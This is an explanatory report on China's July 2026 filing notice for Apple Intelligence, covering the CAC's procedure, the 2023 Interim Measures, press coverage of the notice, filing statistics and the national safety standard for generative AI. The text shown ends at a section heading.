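# China's July 2026 approval of Apple Intelligence

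## What Apple Intelligence is and who regulates AI services in China

Apple Intelligence is the set of generative-AI features that Apple builds into the iPhone, the iPad, the Mac and its other devices. Generative AI is software that produces new text or pictures on request. Apple announced the features in June 2024 and began releasing them in the United States that autumn. It held them back in mainland China, where a company must complete a filing with the state before it offers a generative-AI service to the public. On 15 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, announced that Apple had completed that filing for the iPhone. Many news outlets loosely called this an approval or a licence, and at least one wrongly took it to cover Siri AI, the rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant.

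### What the features do and where they run

Apple Intelligence is mostly small aids inside apps that people already use. Writing Tools rewrites, proofreads or summarises selected text. Mail shows a summary in place of a message's opening lines, and the phone condenses groups of notifications into a sentence or two. Clean Up can remove a stranger from the background of a photograph. Visual Intelligence gives information about things the user points the camera at, such as a plant or a shop front. Live Translation works on text messages and phone calls, while Genmoji and Image Playground make emoji and pictures from written descriptions. Apple's support page for iOS 27, the current iPhone software, lists more than twenty of these older features alongside those introduced with iOS 27. The older features do not all date from 2024; Live Translation, for example, arrived in 2025.

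Outside China, a request can be processed in one of three places. The phone itself handles what it can, using fairly small models (the trained programs that generate the output) stored on the device. This is why, among iPhones, Apple Intelligence runs only on the 15 Pro and anything from the iPhone 16 onward. It needs up to 8 gigabytes of free storage, or up to 14 on some of the newest devices.

Heavier work goes over the internet to larger models on Apple's servers, through a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple (2026) promises that these servers do not store a user's personal data or expose it to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can check this. Among the newest features, Call Context, which finds a booking code in Mail when the user calls an airline, runs entirely on the device. The new Image Playground, which makes photorealistic pictures, runs on the servers, and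 Apple limits how often a user can use it each day. Both features use models that Apple introduced in June 2026 and built with Google and its Gemini models.

Apple Intelligence can also pass requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT when a user asks Siri something that calls for broad general knowledge or wants Writing Tools to compose a text from scratch. This extension is optional, and Apple's own models do the summarising, the proofreading and most of the rest without it.

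### Why Apple could not ship the same design in mainland China

The ChatGPT extension is unavailable in mainland China because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, and Apple provides the extension only in regions where the ChatGPT app and service are available. Apple had to replace it with a Chinese chatbot or offer none, and it chose Alibaba's Qwen.

Replacing the chatbot would not have been enough, because Apple's own models also write text and alter pictures for the public, and the filing duty applies to that activity regardless of who built the model. Much of the work happens on the phone, but the internet regulator's reach extends to models that never contact a server. The July notice dealt specifically with on-device services, those whose model runs on the phone.

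Some reports describe a stricter rule. Techlicious wrote that generative-AI services in China must run on models and infrastructure built by locally licensed companies, and BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* also says the Chinese government requires Apple to use local models. The Interim Measures, the 2023 regulation behind the filing, contain no article that says this. They put duties on whoever provides the service. The stricter rule is also hard to reconcile with August 2026 reports, recalled by Hüber in *Qwen-Chatbot*, that Apple had trained its own language model specifically for China. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence finally rolls out in China* (2026) gives an account that seems safer: Apple had trouble fitting its system to the rules, so it looked for partners whose models already complied. A company may well need a Chinese partner in practice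 even where no rule requires one.

Meanwhile, Apple blocked the features under two rules set out on its support page. Apple Intelligence does not work on devices bought in mainland China. On devices bought elsewhere, it stops working only if the user is in mainland China and has an Apple account registered there. A German tourist in Shanghai with a German iPhone and a German account therefore keeps all the features. Buyers in mainland China could choose a rival phone instead. ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* points out that Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo had already put generative-AI features on their devices. It is hard to say how much this gap hurt Apple, since the same article reports that iPhone shipments in China grew by more than 24% year on year in the second quarter of 2026, before any of the features had launched.

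### The regulators

The CAC controls what companies may publish online in China and, since August 2023, which generative-AI services they may offer to the public. Its provincial offices, such as the one in Shanghai, receive companies' filings, examine them before the national body does, and handle the lighter registrations described below. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology controls telecommunications equipment, and a phone needs the ministry's network access permit before it can be sold in China or used on Chinese networks.

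A phone maker that offers an AI service therefore answers to the CAC for the service and to the ministry for the device. The ministry's role got little attention in July. In October, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the ministry had granted Apple permits to add Alibaba's models to its iPhones, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

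### Filing, registration and the words in the news

Apple completed a process called *bei'an* (备案), which means roughly "putting on record". In Chinese administration, this ordinarily means that a company submits documents to an agency, which keeps them on file. It is a milder requirement than a licence or permission, which is called *xuke* (许可).

For generative AI, there is now little difference between filing and approval. The provider must test its training data and its model's answers against a technical standard and submit the results. Officials review them and can require the company to do more. The provider may not open the service to the public until the filing is complete. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026) says the CAC has to test and approve every AI model before a service can launch. That fairly describes the effect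 on a company's launch date, but it leaves out how much of the testing falls to the provider and makes an entry on a public list sound like a certificate of quality.

Registration, *dengji* (登记), is simpler than filing and is for companies that have no model of their own. Suppose a bank adds a help window to its app and passes customers' questions straight to Qwen. Alibaba has already filed Qwen, so nobody needs to examine it again. The bank registers its help window with the provincial office and names Qwen as the model it uses.

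English-language reports rarely distinguish between these terms. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* uses "cleared" in the headline, "approved" in the first sentence and "registered" in the next, all for the same event. Techlicious also switches from "approval" to "registered". heise online's *Apple Intelligence*, a report on the features' accidental appearance in China in March 2026, describes them as going live without a "license".

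The CAC announced a filing in July. "Registered" is the word most likely to mislead, because in the Chinese system it would literally mean that Apple had only added another company's model to the iPhone and notified the local office. "Licence" overstates it, because it suggests the formal grant of permission that Chinese law calls *xuke*. "Approval" is acceptable in everyday English, as long as readers don't infer that the regulator had endorsed the product or that Apple needed no other permission to launch it.

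### Apple Intelligence and Siri AI

Apple's naming also causes confusion, because "Apple Intelligence" now refers to two generations of software. Apple presented what it called the next generation, along with Siri AI, at its annual developers' conference on 8 June 2026. Only the older generation is on its way to China.

Siri, the voice assistant, is much older than either. The 2024 features improved it modestly. Users could type to it as well as talk, and it understood them better when they stumbled over their words or referred back to an earlier question. Its replacement, Siri AI, can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, look things up on the web and carry out actions inside apps, according to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026). It also has its own app, where users can return to past conversations. Siri AI reached the public with iOS 27 on 14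 September 2026, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), which adds that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training it.

Apple said in its June announcement that Siri AI and the other new features would not be available in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements. The CAC's notice came five weeks later. In *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*, Tolomia (2026) linked the notice to that restriction and described the condition on the rebuilt Siri as "now resolved". The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in *Apple Intelligence to Launch in China* (2026), instead took the notice as the initial clearance for the features announced two years earlier, with no bearing on Siri AI.

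Gruber turned out to be right. 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026) reported that when Apple opened the Chinese features to software developers for testing on 4 November, they included neither Siri AI nor the other new features from June. Apple promises mainland users only a "core set" of features and repeats that the new ones must wait. iPhone users in the European Union did not get Siri AI at its launch either, but they do have the rest of the new generation, which mainland users lack.

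### The position in December 2026

Apple completed the filing in July 2026 and plans to release the features to the Chinese public in December 2026 as part of iOS 27.3, an iPhone update. MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reported that the update was still in testing on 1 December, when Apple issued its third public beta, a trial version open to any volunteer. A day later, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported that the features would come first to iPhones only, and to the iPad, the Mac and the Vision Pro headset once Apple obtains separate clearances for them.

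## The notice of 15 July 2026 and what it covered

The notice that made Apple's filing public consists of a title, one sentence and a table with seven entries. The CAC published it on the afternoon of Wednesday 15 July 2026. At 16:04 Beijing time the business news service Yicai published a brief, 第一财经's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026), citing the CAC's website. Seven minutes later the state news agency Xinhua republished the notice as 新华网's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), citing the CAC's account on the messaging app WeChat. Both give the notice's sentence in the same words.

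### The wording

The title translates roughly as "Announcement of filing information for seven on-device generative-AI services for mobile phones". In the sentence below it, the CAC says that the internet authorities and other departments, which it does not name, have been handling filings in an orderly way under the Interim Measures to promote the innovative development and standardised use of generative AI. It then publishes the filing information for the newly added services, naming only "Apple Intelligence" in the text and listing the other six in the table.

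Most of this wording is standard. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* describes a CAC announcement of March 2026 with the same legal basis and a similar aim. Still, the wording shows that the regulator was publishing information about filings that companies had already completed. Neither *xuke* (permission) nor *pizhun* (批准), the ordinary word for official approval, appears in the notice's title or the sentence.

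### Apple's entry in the table

The CAC issued the table as an image. Chinese news outlets copied out these details for Apple:

| Item | Apple's entry |
|---|---|
| Service | Apple智能 (Apple Intelligence) |
| Filer | 苹果技术开发（上海）有限公司 (Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) Co., Ltd.) |
| Filing number | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 |
| Where it applies | Apple phones |
| Filing date | 8 July 2026 |

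The filing date and the filer are well documented. *上线在即？* (2026), an article on the news portal Sina (新浪网), lists all seven services with the same filing date, 8 July, and describes Apple's as the one for Apple phones. *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026), from the state portal China.org.cn, gives the same date for Apple and names the Shanghai company. (It also wrongly says the Interim Measures took effect that day, almost three years after they actually did.) Apple had therefore completed the filing a week before it became public. Techlicious mistook the publication date for the filing date when it reported that the CAC had registered the service "this week".

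The filer is a subsidiary of Apple. *Apple forms Shanghai data-processing venture as AI push in China still in limbo*, by Deng in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the subsidiary had a registered capital of US$35 million and would work on software development, big-data services, storage and data processing. The legal duties fall on the provider named in this column, so Apple's subsidiary, not Alibaba, has to answer to the CAC for the service.

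The evidence for the filing number is thinner. It comes from another Sina article, 新浪网's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026), which is wrong on at least one related point. It calls Apple the last of the big brands to complete the process, although all seven filings have the same date. It also predicted that the features would arrive in the first release of iOS 27, which they did not. The number still looks plausible. It starts with "Shanghai", the city where the filer is based, followed by the Chinese name of the service in Latin letters. The Shanghai prefix fits the process described in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on the Guangzhou city government's website, in which provincial offices pass these filings up to the national CAC and the numbers go online once a filing is complete.

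The last twelve digits could be a date, 16 June 2025, followed by a serial number, 0057. If so, the authorities numbered Apple's file more than a year before the filing was complete. This is a guess, because the article doesn't explain the digits.

### A separate notice for phones

The CAC usually announces new filings in two-month batches. The March announcement, for instance, covered January and February and listed 48 new services. A report by the Chinese internet company NetEase, carried in 新浪网's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026), puts the May and June batch at 120 and the total at 988 by 30 June. A filing dated 8 July was just too late for that batch and would normally have been announced with the other July and August filings, probably in September.

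Instead the CAC gave the phone services their own notice within a week, without explaining why. Phone makers release many of their new models in September, and industry insiders told the *Beijing News* that several brands might launch AI phones that month (陈, 张 and colleagues, *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应*, 2026). A list published in the middle of that season would have been late for them. This may have influenced the decision, but nobody at the CAC has confirmed it.

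The table was also unusual. The April 2024 list gave each service's model name, filing entity, territory and number, according to *China*, a legal-news brief from DataGuidance. *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* (李, 2026), from the research institute of the Guangzhou newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, compared the July notice with its predecessors and found two differences. The CAC labelled all seven services as on-device phone services, and it gave each one an "applicable scenario", which in every case was a single brand of phone.

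*China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026), from the financial magazine Caixin, describes the notice as the first time the CAC cleared models made specifically for smartphones. Huawei, Oppo and vivo already offered generative AI features on their phones before July, but the CAC had not previously published a list of services defined by running on a phone. The industry analyst Ding Shaojiang told the *Beijing News* that the group filing formally brought AI on phones under standardised management. Oppo played down its own filing as a routine compliance step.

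The notice also doesn't list every AI product for phones. 陈 and colleagues reported that on the same day, Beijing added Doubao Phone Assistant to the city's own list of completed filings. That product is not among the seven in the notice.

### What the notice leaves out

The CAC gave no launch date and did not say which features Apple would offer, which iPhone models would get them or which version of iOS they would need. NetEase pointed this out within about an hour of the announcement and told readers to wait for Apple.

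Apple's entry does not name an underlying model. "Apple Intelligence" is a product name, whereas four of the seven names in the table contain the Chinese term for "large model". Much of the press described the filing as clearance for a product that runs on Alibaba's Qwen, but the notice contains no evidence for or against this. However, Apple completed a full filing, which suggests that the service contains a model that nobody had filed before. If Apple had only passed its users' requests to Qwen, the lighter registration would have been the natural route.

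The CAC also published no test scores, no sample questions and no description of how Apple's service handled the questions. An outsider can infer from the entry in the notice that officials were satisfied, but not how easily Apple satisfied them or after how many attempts.

The notice sets out no conditions. The CAC may have imposed none, or it may have agreed on some with Apple and kept them private.

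The title refers to on-device services, but outside China, Apple's servers do some of the work through Private Cloud Compute. The CAC did not mention server processing, so it is unclear from the notice alone whether a Chinese version of that arrangement would fall under this filing, another company's, or none.

### How the press described it

Reuters stayed close to the document. According to *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China* (Sellers, 2026), Reuters reported that the regulator had registered the service for use on iPhones, "paving the way" for a rollout. Besides using the word "registered", the report names the right device and does not promise a launch. Caixin wrote of "regulatory approval" and said a path was now open. The regulatory news service MLex was less consistent. In the text of *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026),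 it referred to "a key regulatory hurdle", which leaves room for other hurdles, but it wrote in the headline that China had cleared the services for rollout.

Other outlets went further. ChannelNews wrote that Apple had secured regulatory approval "to launch" the features, but added that Apple had not confirmed when they would be available. Pandey (2026), in *Apple clears biggest hurdle to bringing Apple Intelligence to China*, wrote that the regulators had cleared the service "for launch". Techlicious called the CAC's approval the "last major hurdle".

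There is some truth in all of these, since the filing had to come before any launch and that obstacle was gone after 8 July. But "approval to launch" suggests that a regulator reviewed a planned launch and agreed to it, and the notice contains nothing about a launch or plans for one. The phrase also implies that only the CAC's approval mattered, although Apple needed permits from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology too. In hindsight, Techlicious's version is therefore the least accurate, while "biggest hurdle", as in Pandey's headline, is easier to defend.

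Some Chinese writers also overstated the step, so translation is not to blame for all of this. The Sina article that printed the filing number called the filing the end point of compliance. Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026) has an excited headline but a fairly sober text, which notes that Apple had announced no timeline and still had compliance and technical problems to solve, such as the features' reliance on Google's image search.

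On the day itself, China.org.cn quoted Liu Dingding, a technology analyst, who called the filing a big step for Apple but said that it did not mean an immediate launch and that the date was still unknown. An industry insider similarly told the *Beijing News* that completing a filing is different from opening the features to users.

### iPhones only

The title of the notice limits all seven services to mobile phones, and Apple's entry limits its service to Apple phones. The filing therefore did not cover the iPad, the Mac or the Vision Pro headset, although China.org.cn loosely described the product as designed for the brand's "devices".

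News coverage on 15 July could have given readers a different impression. Alibaba issued a statement that day about bringing Qwen to Chinese users of iOS, iPadOS, macOS and visionOS, which together cover all four kinds of device. 李 printed it alongside the CAC's announcement, as did 陈 and colleagues. The statement described where Qwen would eventually be available, while the CAC's announcement listed what Apple had filed.

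## The 2023 Interim Measures and the filing procedure

The CAC and six other government bodies, including the ministries for industry and public security, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023, three months after the CAC released a draft. The regulation has only 24 articles. It requires a company like Apple to assess its service and file it, but doesn't describe the assessment, set a deadline for officials or explain what happens to a company that falls short. Those details have to come from local guides and from lawyers who have taken clients through the process.

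### Which services the Interim Measures cover

AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 2 applies the rules to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. An Apple engineer in Shanghai could therefore try out a model at work without a filing, but Apple would need one to offer the same model to iPhone owners.

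Article 2 does not exempt models that run on a phone. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers a generative AI service, including through a programmable interface (a connection that lets one company's software use another's). Alibaba can be a provider when it supplies Qwen through such an interface, and Apple can be one when it shows Qwen's answers to its own customers.

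### Duties over content and data

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". They must not produce material that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. Violent, obscene and false material is also banned. Providers must take steps to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and design algorithms. Since November 2025, a national standard has set out the detailed safety requirements. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* is an English translation of that standard.

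Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires training data and any underlying model to come from lawful sources, and it requires consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Article 11 forbids providers from collecting personal information they don't need or illegally keeping usage records that can identify users.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible for generated content as its producer. If Writing Tools turned a harmless email into a banned slogan, Apple's subsidiary would be responsible for the slogan. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If the provider discovers that a user is using the service illegally, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records, and report the activity to the authorities.

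This duty is awkward for an on-device service because it begins with discovery, and a company that never sees what its customers generate will discover very little. The drafters seem to have had a chatbot on a server in mind. On a phone, much more depends on how the model behaves before it is released, so officials have good reason to test it then.

### Article 17 and its odd timing

Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social ..." to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what appears in a news feed or a list of videos. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, call this assessment and filing the core regulatory requirement for generative AI products.

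The Interim Measures don't define "public opinion properties". A public chatbot probably has them, but it's much less clear that a tool that shortens a private email or removes a stranger from a holiday photo does. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that officials read the phrase broadly. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. In the lawyers' experience, the filing requirement applied to practically all generative AI open to the public, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses. Apple would have had little room to argue that its features were too modest to require filing.

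Under the 2022 regulation, a company must file within ten working days of starting to provide its service. Read literally, then, Article 17 allows a company to launch first and file afterwards, and no other article of the Interim Measures requires filing before launch. In practice, companies file before they launch, using a form called a "launch filing form" (上线备案表).

According to Bit Wise's reconstruction, officials added a second procedure alongside the old one. The 2022 algorithm filing still exists and is largely a formality. Since 2023, providers of public generative AI have also had to go through what lawyers call the large-model filing, in which officials test the model themselves. Apple completed this second filing, which is the one the CAC announces in its lists. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow.

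Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), drawing on their work at the law firm Fangda Partners, describe the same "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. They assess each component of a product separately. If a product combines generative AI with a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm, the generative part needs the new filing and the other two need the old one.

### Foreign services, foreign owners and penalties

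Apple could not have avoided these duties by serving Chinese users from another country. Under Article 20, when a service provided from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies so that they can take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking.

Article 23 requires foreign investment in generative AI to comply with the laws on foreign investment. It sets no ownership limit of its own, and a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary can file. *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, published by AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with these procedures, confirms this for the older algorithm filing but warns that foreign-owned companies can find approval hard to get.

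Apple had few precedents to follow. *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (Beijing Municipal Government, November 2025) reported that the voice assistant in a new electric Mercedes-Benz had become the city's first filed model from a foreign company, and one of the first in the country. Beijing had 163 filed models by then.

The location of a foreign company's servers may complicate approval more than its ownership does. According to Yin and colleagues, the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they rely on infrastructure abroad, because that infrastructure lies outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lacks the controls on sensitive content that Chinese rules require. An on-device model avoids most of this difficulty, but a version of Apple Intelligence that sent Chinese users' requests to Private Cloud Compute servers overseas would have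 faced it.

The penalties in the Interim Measures are mild. Article 21 applies the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws have none, officials can warn or publicly criticise a provider or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, a briefing by the accounting firm PwC (2023), notes that the final text dropped the fines and the power to terminate a service that were in the 2023 draft.

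Enforcement has become tougher than these provisions suggest. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses in AI applications, with unfiled and unregistered models among its first targets. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊*, a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). That total also includes products with other faults, such as weak content filters or missing labels.

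### An application from start to finish

The Guangzhou guide sets out the procedure in six steps. Apple's subsidiary filed in Shanghai, where the details may differ, but the sequence should be similar because every application ends up with the CAC.

The company begins by reporting to the provincial office, which gives it the filing form. It then prepares its papers, assesses its own service and sets up accounts for the officials who will test it. The main documents are:

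- the completed form, which covers the service's functions, algorithms, training data and content moderation
- a security assessment report
- the service agreement for users and the privacy policy
- the rules that staff followed when they labelled training data
- the list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions

The guide calls for two kinds of test account, one with the provider's additional moderation, such as a keyword filter, and one without it. Officials can then see both what customers would see and what the model produces by itself.

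Next, the provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it finds problems, it sends comments, and the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once the office is satisfied, it refers the application to the CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical evaluation. If the application passes, the company receives a filing number. If it fails at this stage, the company has to start the filing again, so a national rejection is a much bigger setback than a provincial one.

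Nobody outside the system knows exactly what the testers ask. The people Bit Wise interviewed agreed that politically and socially sensitive content was the top priority, and some believed that the CAC had contracted the testing out to other organisations. They disagreed about the provincial offices. Some had seen these offices run their own tests, while others thought they merely forwarded documents to Beijing. The Guangzhou guide, which assigns the provincial office a substantive test, is better evidence on this point because the interviews are more than two years old and the lawyers said the process kept changing.

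The latest regular announcement from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), also requires providers to display the filed or registered service they use after the CAC publishes the filing. They must show the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. When Apple Intelligence launches in China, iPhone owners should be able to find this information.

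### How long a filing takes

The Interim Measures set no time limit for the officials, and neither does the Guangzhou guide. The nearest thing to an official figure comes from Beijing, where city officials said at a February 2026 press conference that they had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials were presenting their own achievements, and the report doesn't specify whether the two months start with the first contact or with a complete set of papers. The difference could matter a great deal to a company that spends half a year preparing.

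AppInChina says the older algorithm filing takes up to 40 working days. That figure excludes the large-model filing, which providers of public generative AI must also complete.

Individual filings can also take much longer than the average. If the digits in Apple's filing number contain a date, its file was open for almost thirteen months, more than six times the Beijing average.

### Registration, and which route a phone needs

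A company that registers still submits documents to the provincial office, but under the Guangzhou guide it does not need to include a security assessment report. The process ends at the local level.

| | Filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A company's own model | A feature that directly calls a filed model |
| Security assessment report | Yes | No |
| Reviewer | Provincial office, then the CAC | Provincial office |
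| Result | Filing number | Launch number |

Calling Qwen from the phone typically requires registration. Sabio writes in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* that a connected device that directly uses a filed model will probably need only registration, even if the company behind it is foreign.

A model stored on the phone may need a full filing. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* lists this as a requirement for models that a company has developed independently, fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes) or deployed independently. Apple's China model, if it exists as reported, would fall into the first or second category. An unmodified copy of Qwen on the iPhone might well fall into the third, since Apple would be running it without calling Alibaba's service.

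This weakens the inference from the July notice that Apple has a new model of its own, since a full filing would also fit a copy of a model that Alibaba had already filed. Mercedes, for comparison, completed a full filing in its own name for an assistant that uses generative AI from Douyin, the Chinese sister company of TikTok. However, the list of three is a consultancy's summary of official practice. The CAC's own announcements are less detailed, referring only to applications that "directly call" a filed model through an interface "or other means".

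Apple's Chinese product combines an on-device model with a chatbot, and no published rule covers that combination. The component-by-component approach that Yin and colleagues describe would suggest a filing for the on-device model and a registration for the feature that calls Qwen. Officials may instead have examined the whole product under one filing, or they may treat the chatbot as Alibaba's service and expect nothing more from Apple. Apple's single entry in the July table is consistent with all three possibilities.

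### Whether filing is only a notification

The legal texts provide a good case that the procedure is only a filing, not a permit. The law uses the mild term *bei'an* ("filing"). The 2022 regulation lets companies file after they have started providing a service. Article 23 of the Interim Measures separately requires providers to obtain administrative permits where other laws require them, which would be hard to explain if the filing were already a permit.

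Chinese legal scholars dispute the legal nature of even the older procedure, algorithm filing, according to Liu Tianlong's *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025). The paper argues that the state should treat algorithm filing as an "administrative fact", roughly an official act that records something without granting or refusing a right.

Bit Wise points out that two well-known scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether China in effect licenses generative AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated the process more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Bit Wise's own research supports Sheehan on the large-model filing, because officials get access to the model before the public does,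 can demand repeated rounds of changes and can keep it offline.

Outside legislation, officials also tend to describe the procedure as approval. The Guangzhou guide uses *shenpi* (审批), "examine and approve", for what the provincial office does. Beijing's city government described the Mercedes model as "approved for operation" after a review by several national authorities.

App stores make it even harder to launch first and file later. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store, which Han Kun's lawyers do not name, removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT and told developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. Huawei's store added a special check on filings during the 2026 campaign. Apple now does something similar with other developers' apps. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect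 in China* (2026) reports that in November Apple added a page where developers can submit declarations for generative-AI apps they distribute in mainland China.

The law words filing as a notification, but in practice it works almost entirely like a request for permission. Apple could not launch Apple Intelligence just by submitting a filing, as it could have if only notification were required.

However, the missing name has consequences. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because if it doesn't pass, it adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time, with no deadline to hold officials to and perhaps no final refusal to challenge. The CAC publishes only the successes, so outsiders can't work out the failure rate or how many applicants are still waiting.

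### How many services have filed

By the time Apple completed its filing, the procedure was routine for Chinese companies. The table below shows how quickly it has grown.

| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | | | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
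| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2024 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024), and those for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert also reported the new filings and registrations for the first four months of 2026, and the last row is from the CAC's November announcement. These figures were used to calculate the July–August row, the new registrations for May and June, and the running totals for February, April and August.

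The 120 new filings in May and June equaled the total for the previous four months. Registrations have since grown faster than filings, with nearly five times as many registrations in September and October as in January and February. One likely reason is that more companies now build on existing models than train their own. The campaign against unregistered products may also have pushed companies that had ignored the rule to comply.

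Shanghai, where Apple filed, had 171 filed services by 15 July, according to figures from the city's internet regulator that Wallstreetcn reported. That is roughly a sixth of the national total at the end of June. Beijing already had more in January, with over 200 filed models, about 30% of the national total at the time, according to the municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

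### On-device services and newer rules

The CAC has not cited any separate regulation for on-device phone services. After announcing seven in July, it announced three more on 23 September, including YOYO Claw, again under the Interim Measures, according to Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). The November announcement includes three on-device services among the 133 new filings, on the same legal basis. Apple appears to have gone through the general procedure, applied to a phone instead of a website. It is unknown whether the testers use special methods for models that work offline.

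Newer rules for AI services that imitate human companionship took effect on 15 July 2026, the day of the CAC's phone notice. According to Yin and colleagues, such services need a security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. Apple's writing and photo tools don't appear to imitate companionship, so these rules probably affect Apple little for now, though they could apply to a more conversational Siri.

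A full AI law may eventually replace or absorb some of these measures. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency and one of the seven bodies that issued the Interim Measures, said it would speed up work on such a law.

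## The content tests and labelling rules a filed service must meet

The security assessment that goes with a filing consists mostly of tests on the model and its training data. Officials released a draft of detailed instructions for these tests in October 2023 and the final version in February 2024. A national standard with largely the same numbers took effect on 1 November 2025, eight months before Apple completed its filing. Separate rules, in force since September 2025, require providers to label the text and pictures their services generate.

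### From a technical document to a national standard

The 2024 instructions are the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued by TC260, the cybersecurity committee of the Standardization Administration of China. A provider could run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. The provider had to record whether the service met each clause, and its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance had to sign the report.

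The current text is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "GB/T" prefix means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, since mandatory standards use "GB" alone. A company that wants to file still has good reason to follow it, because its stated purposes include supporting filing and registration.

The four best-known figures from 2024 remain: at least 2,000 test questions, a 90% pass rate on outputs, at least 95% refusal of questions the model should refuse and at most 5% refusal of questions it should answer. Only the 90% pass rate is in the main text. The other three are now in an appendix marked "for reference", so a provider may have some room to use a different method, though it is not clear how much the CAC would allow.

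Other provisions changed more:

| Subject | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's foundation model | Must be a filed one | No such clause |
| Users who keep entering banned material | Suspension or similar after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and announces its own limit |
| Chips | Supply-chain check | No such clause |
| Backdoors hidden in the model | No such clause | Regular checks |
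| Test questions | Cover every listed risk | Also cover every type of output and every supported language |
| AI that deceives people or copies itself | Providers should be cautious | No such clause |
| Models that run on a device | No such clause | A section of their own |

Many of the companies subject to the standard helped draft it. Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu are listed as drafting organisations for both texts, the phone maker Oppo is listed only for the second, and Apple is listed for neither.

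### The 31 risks

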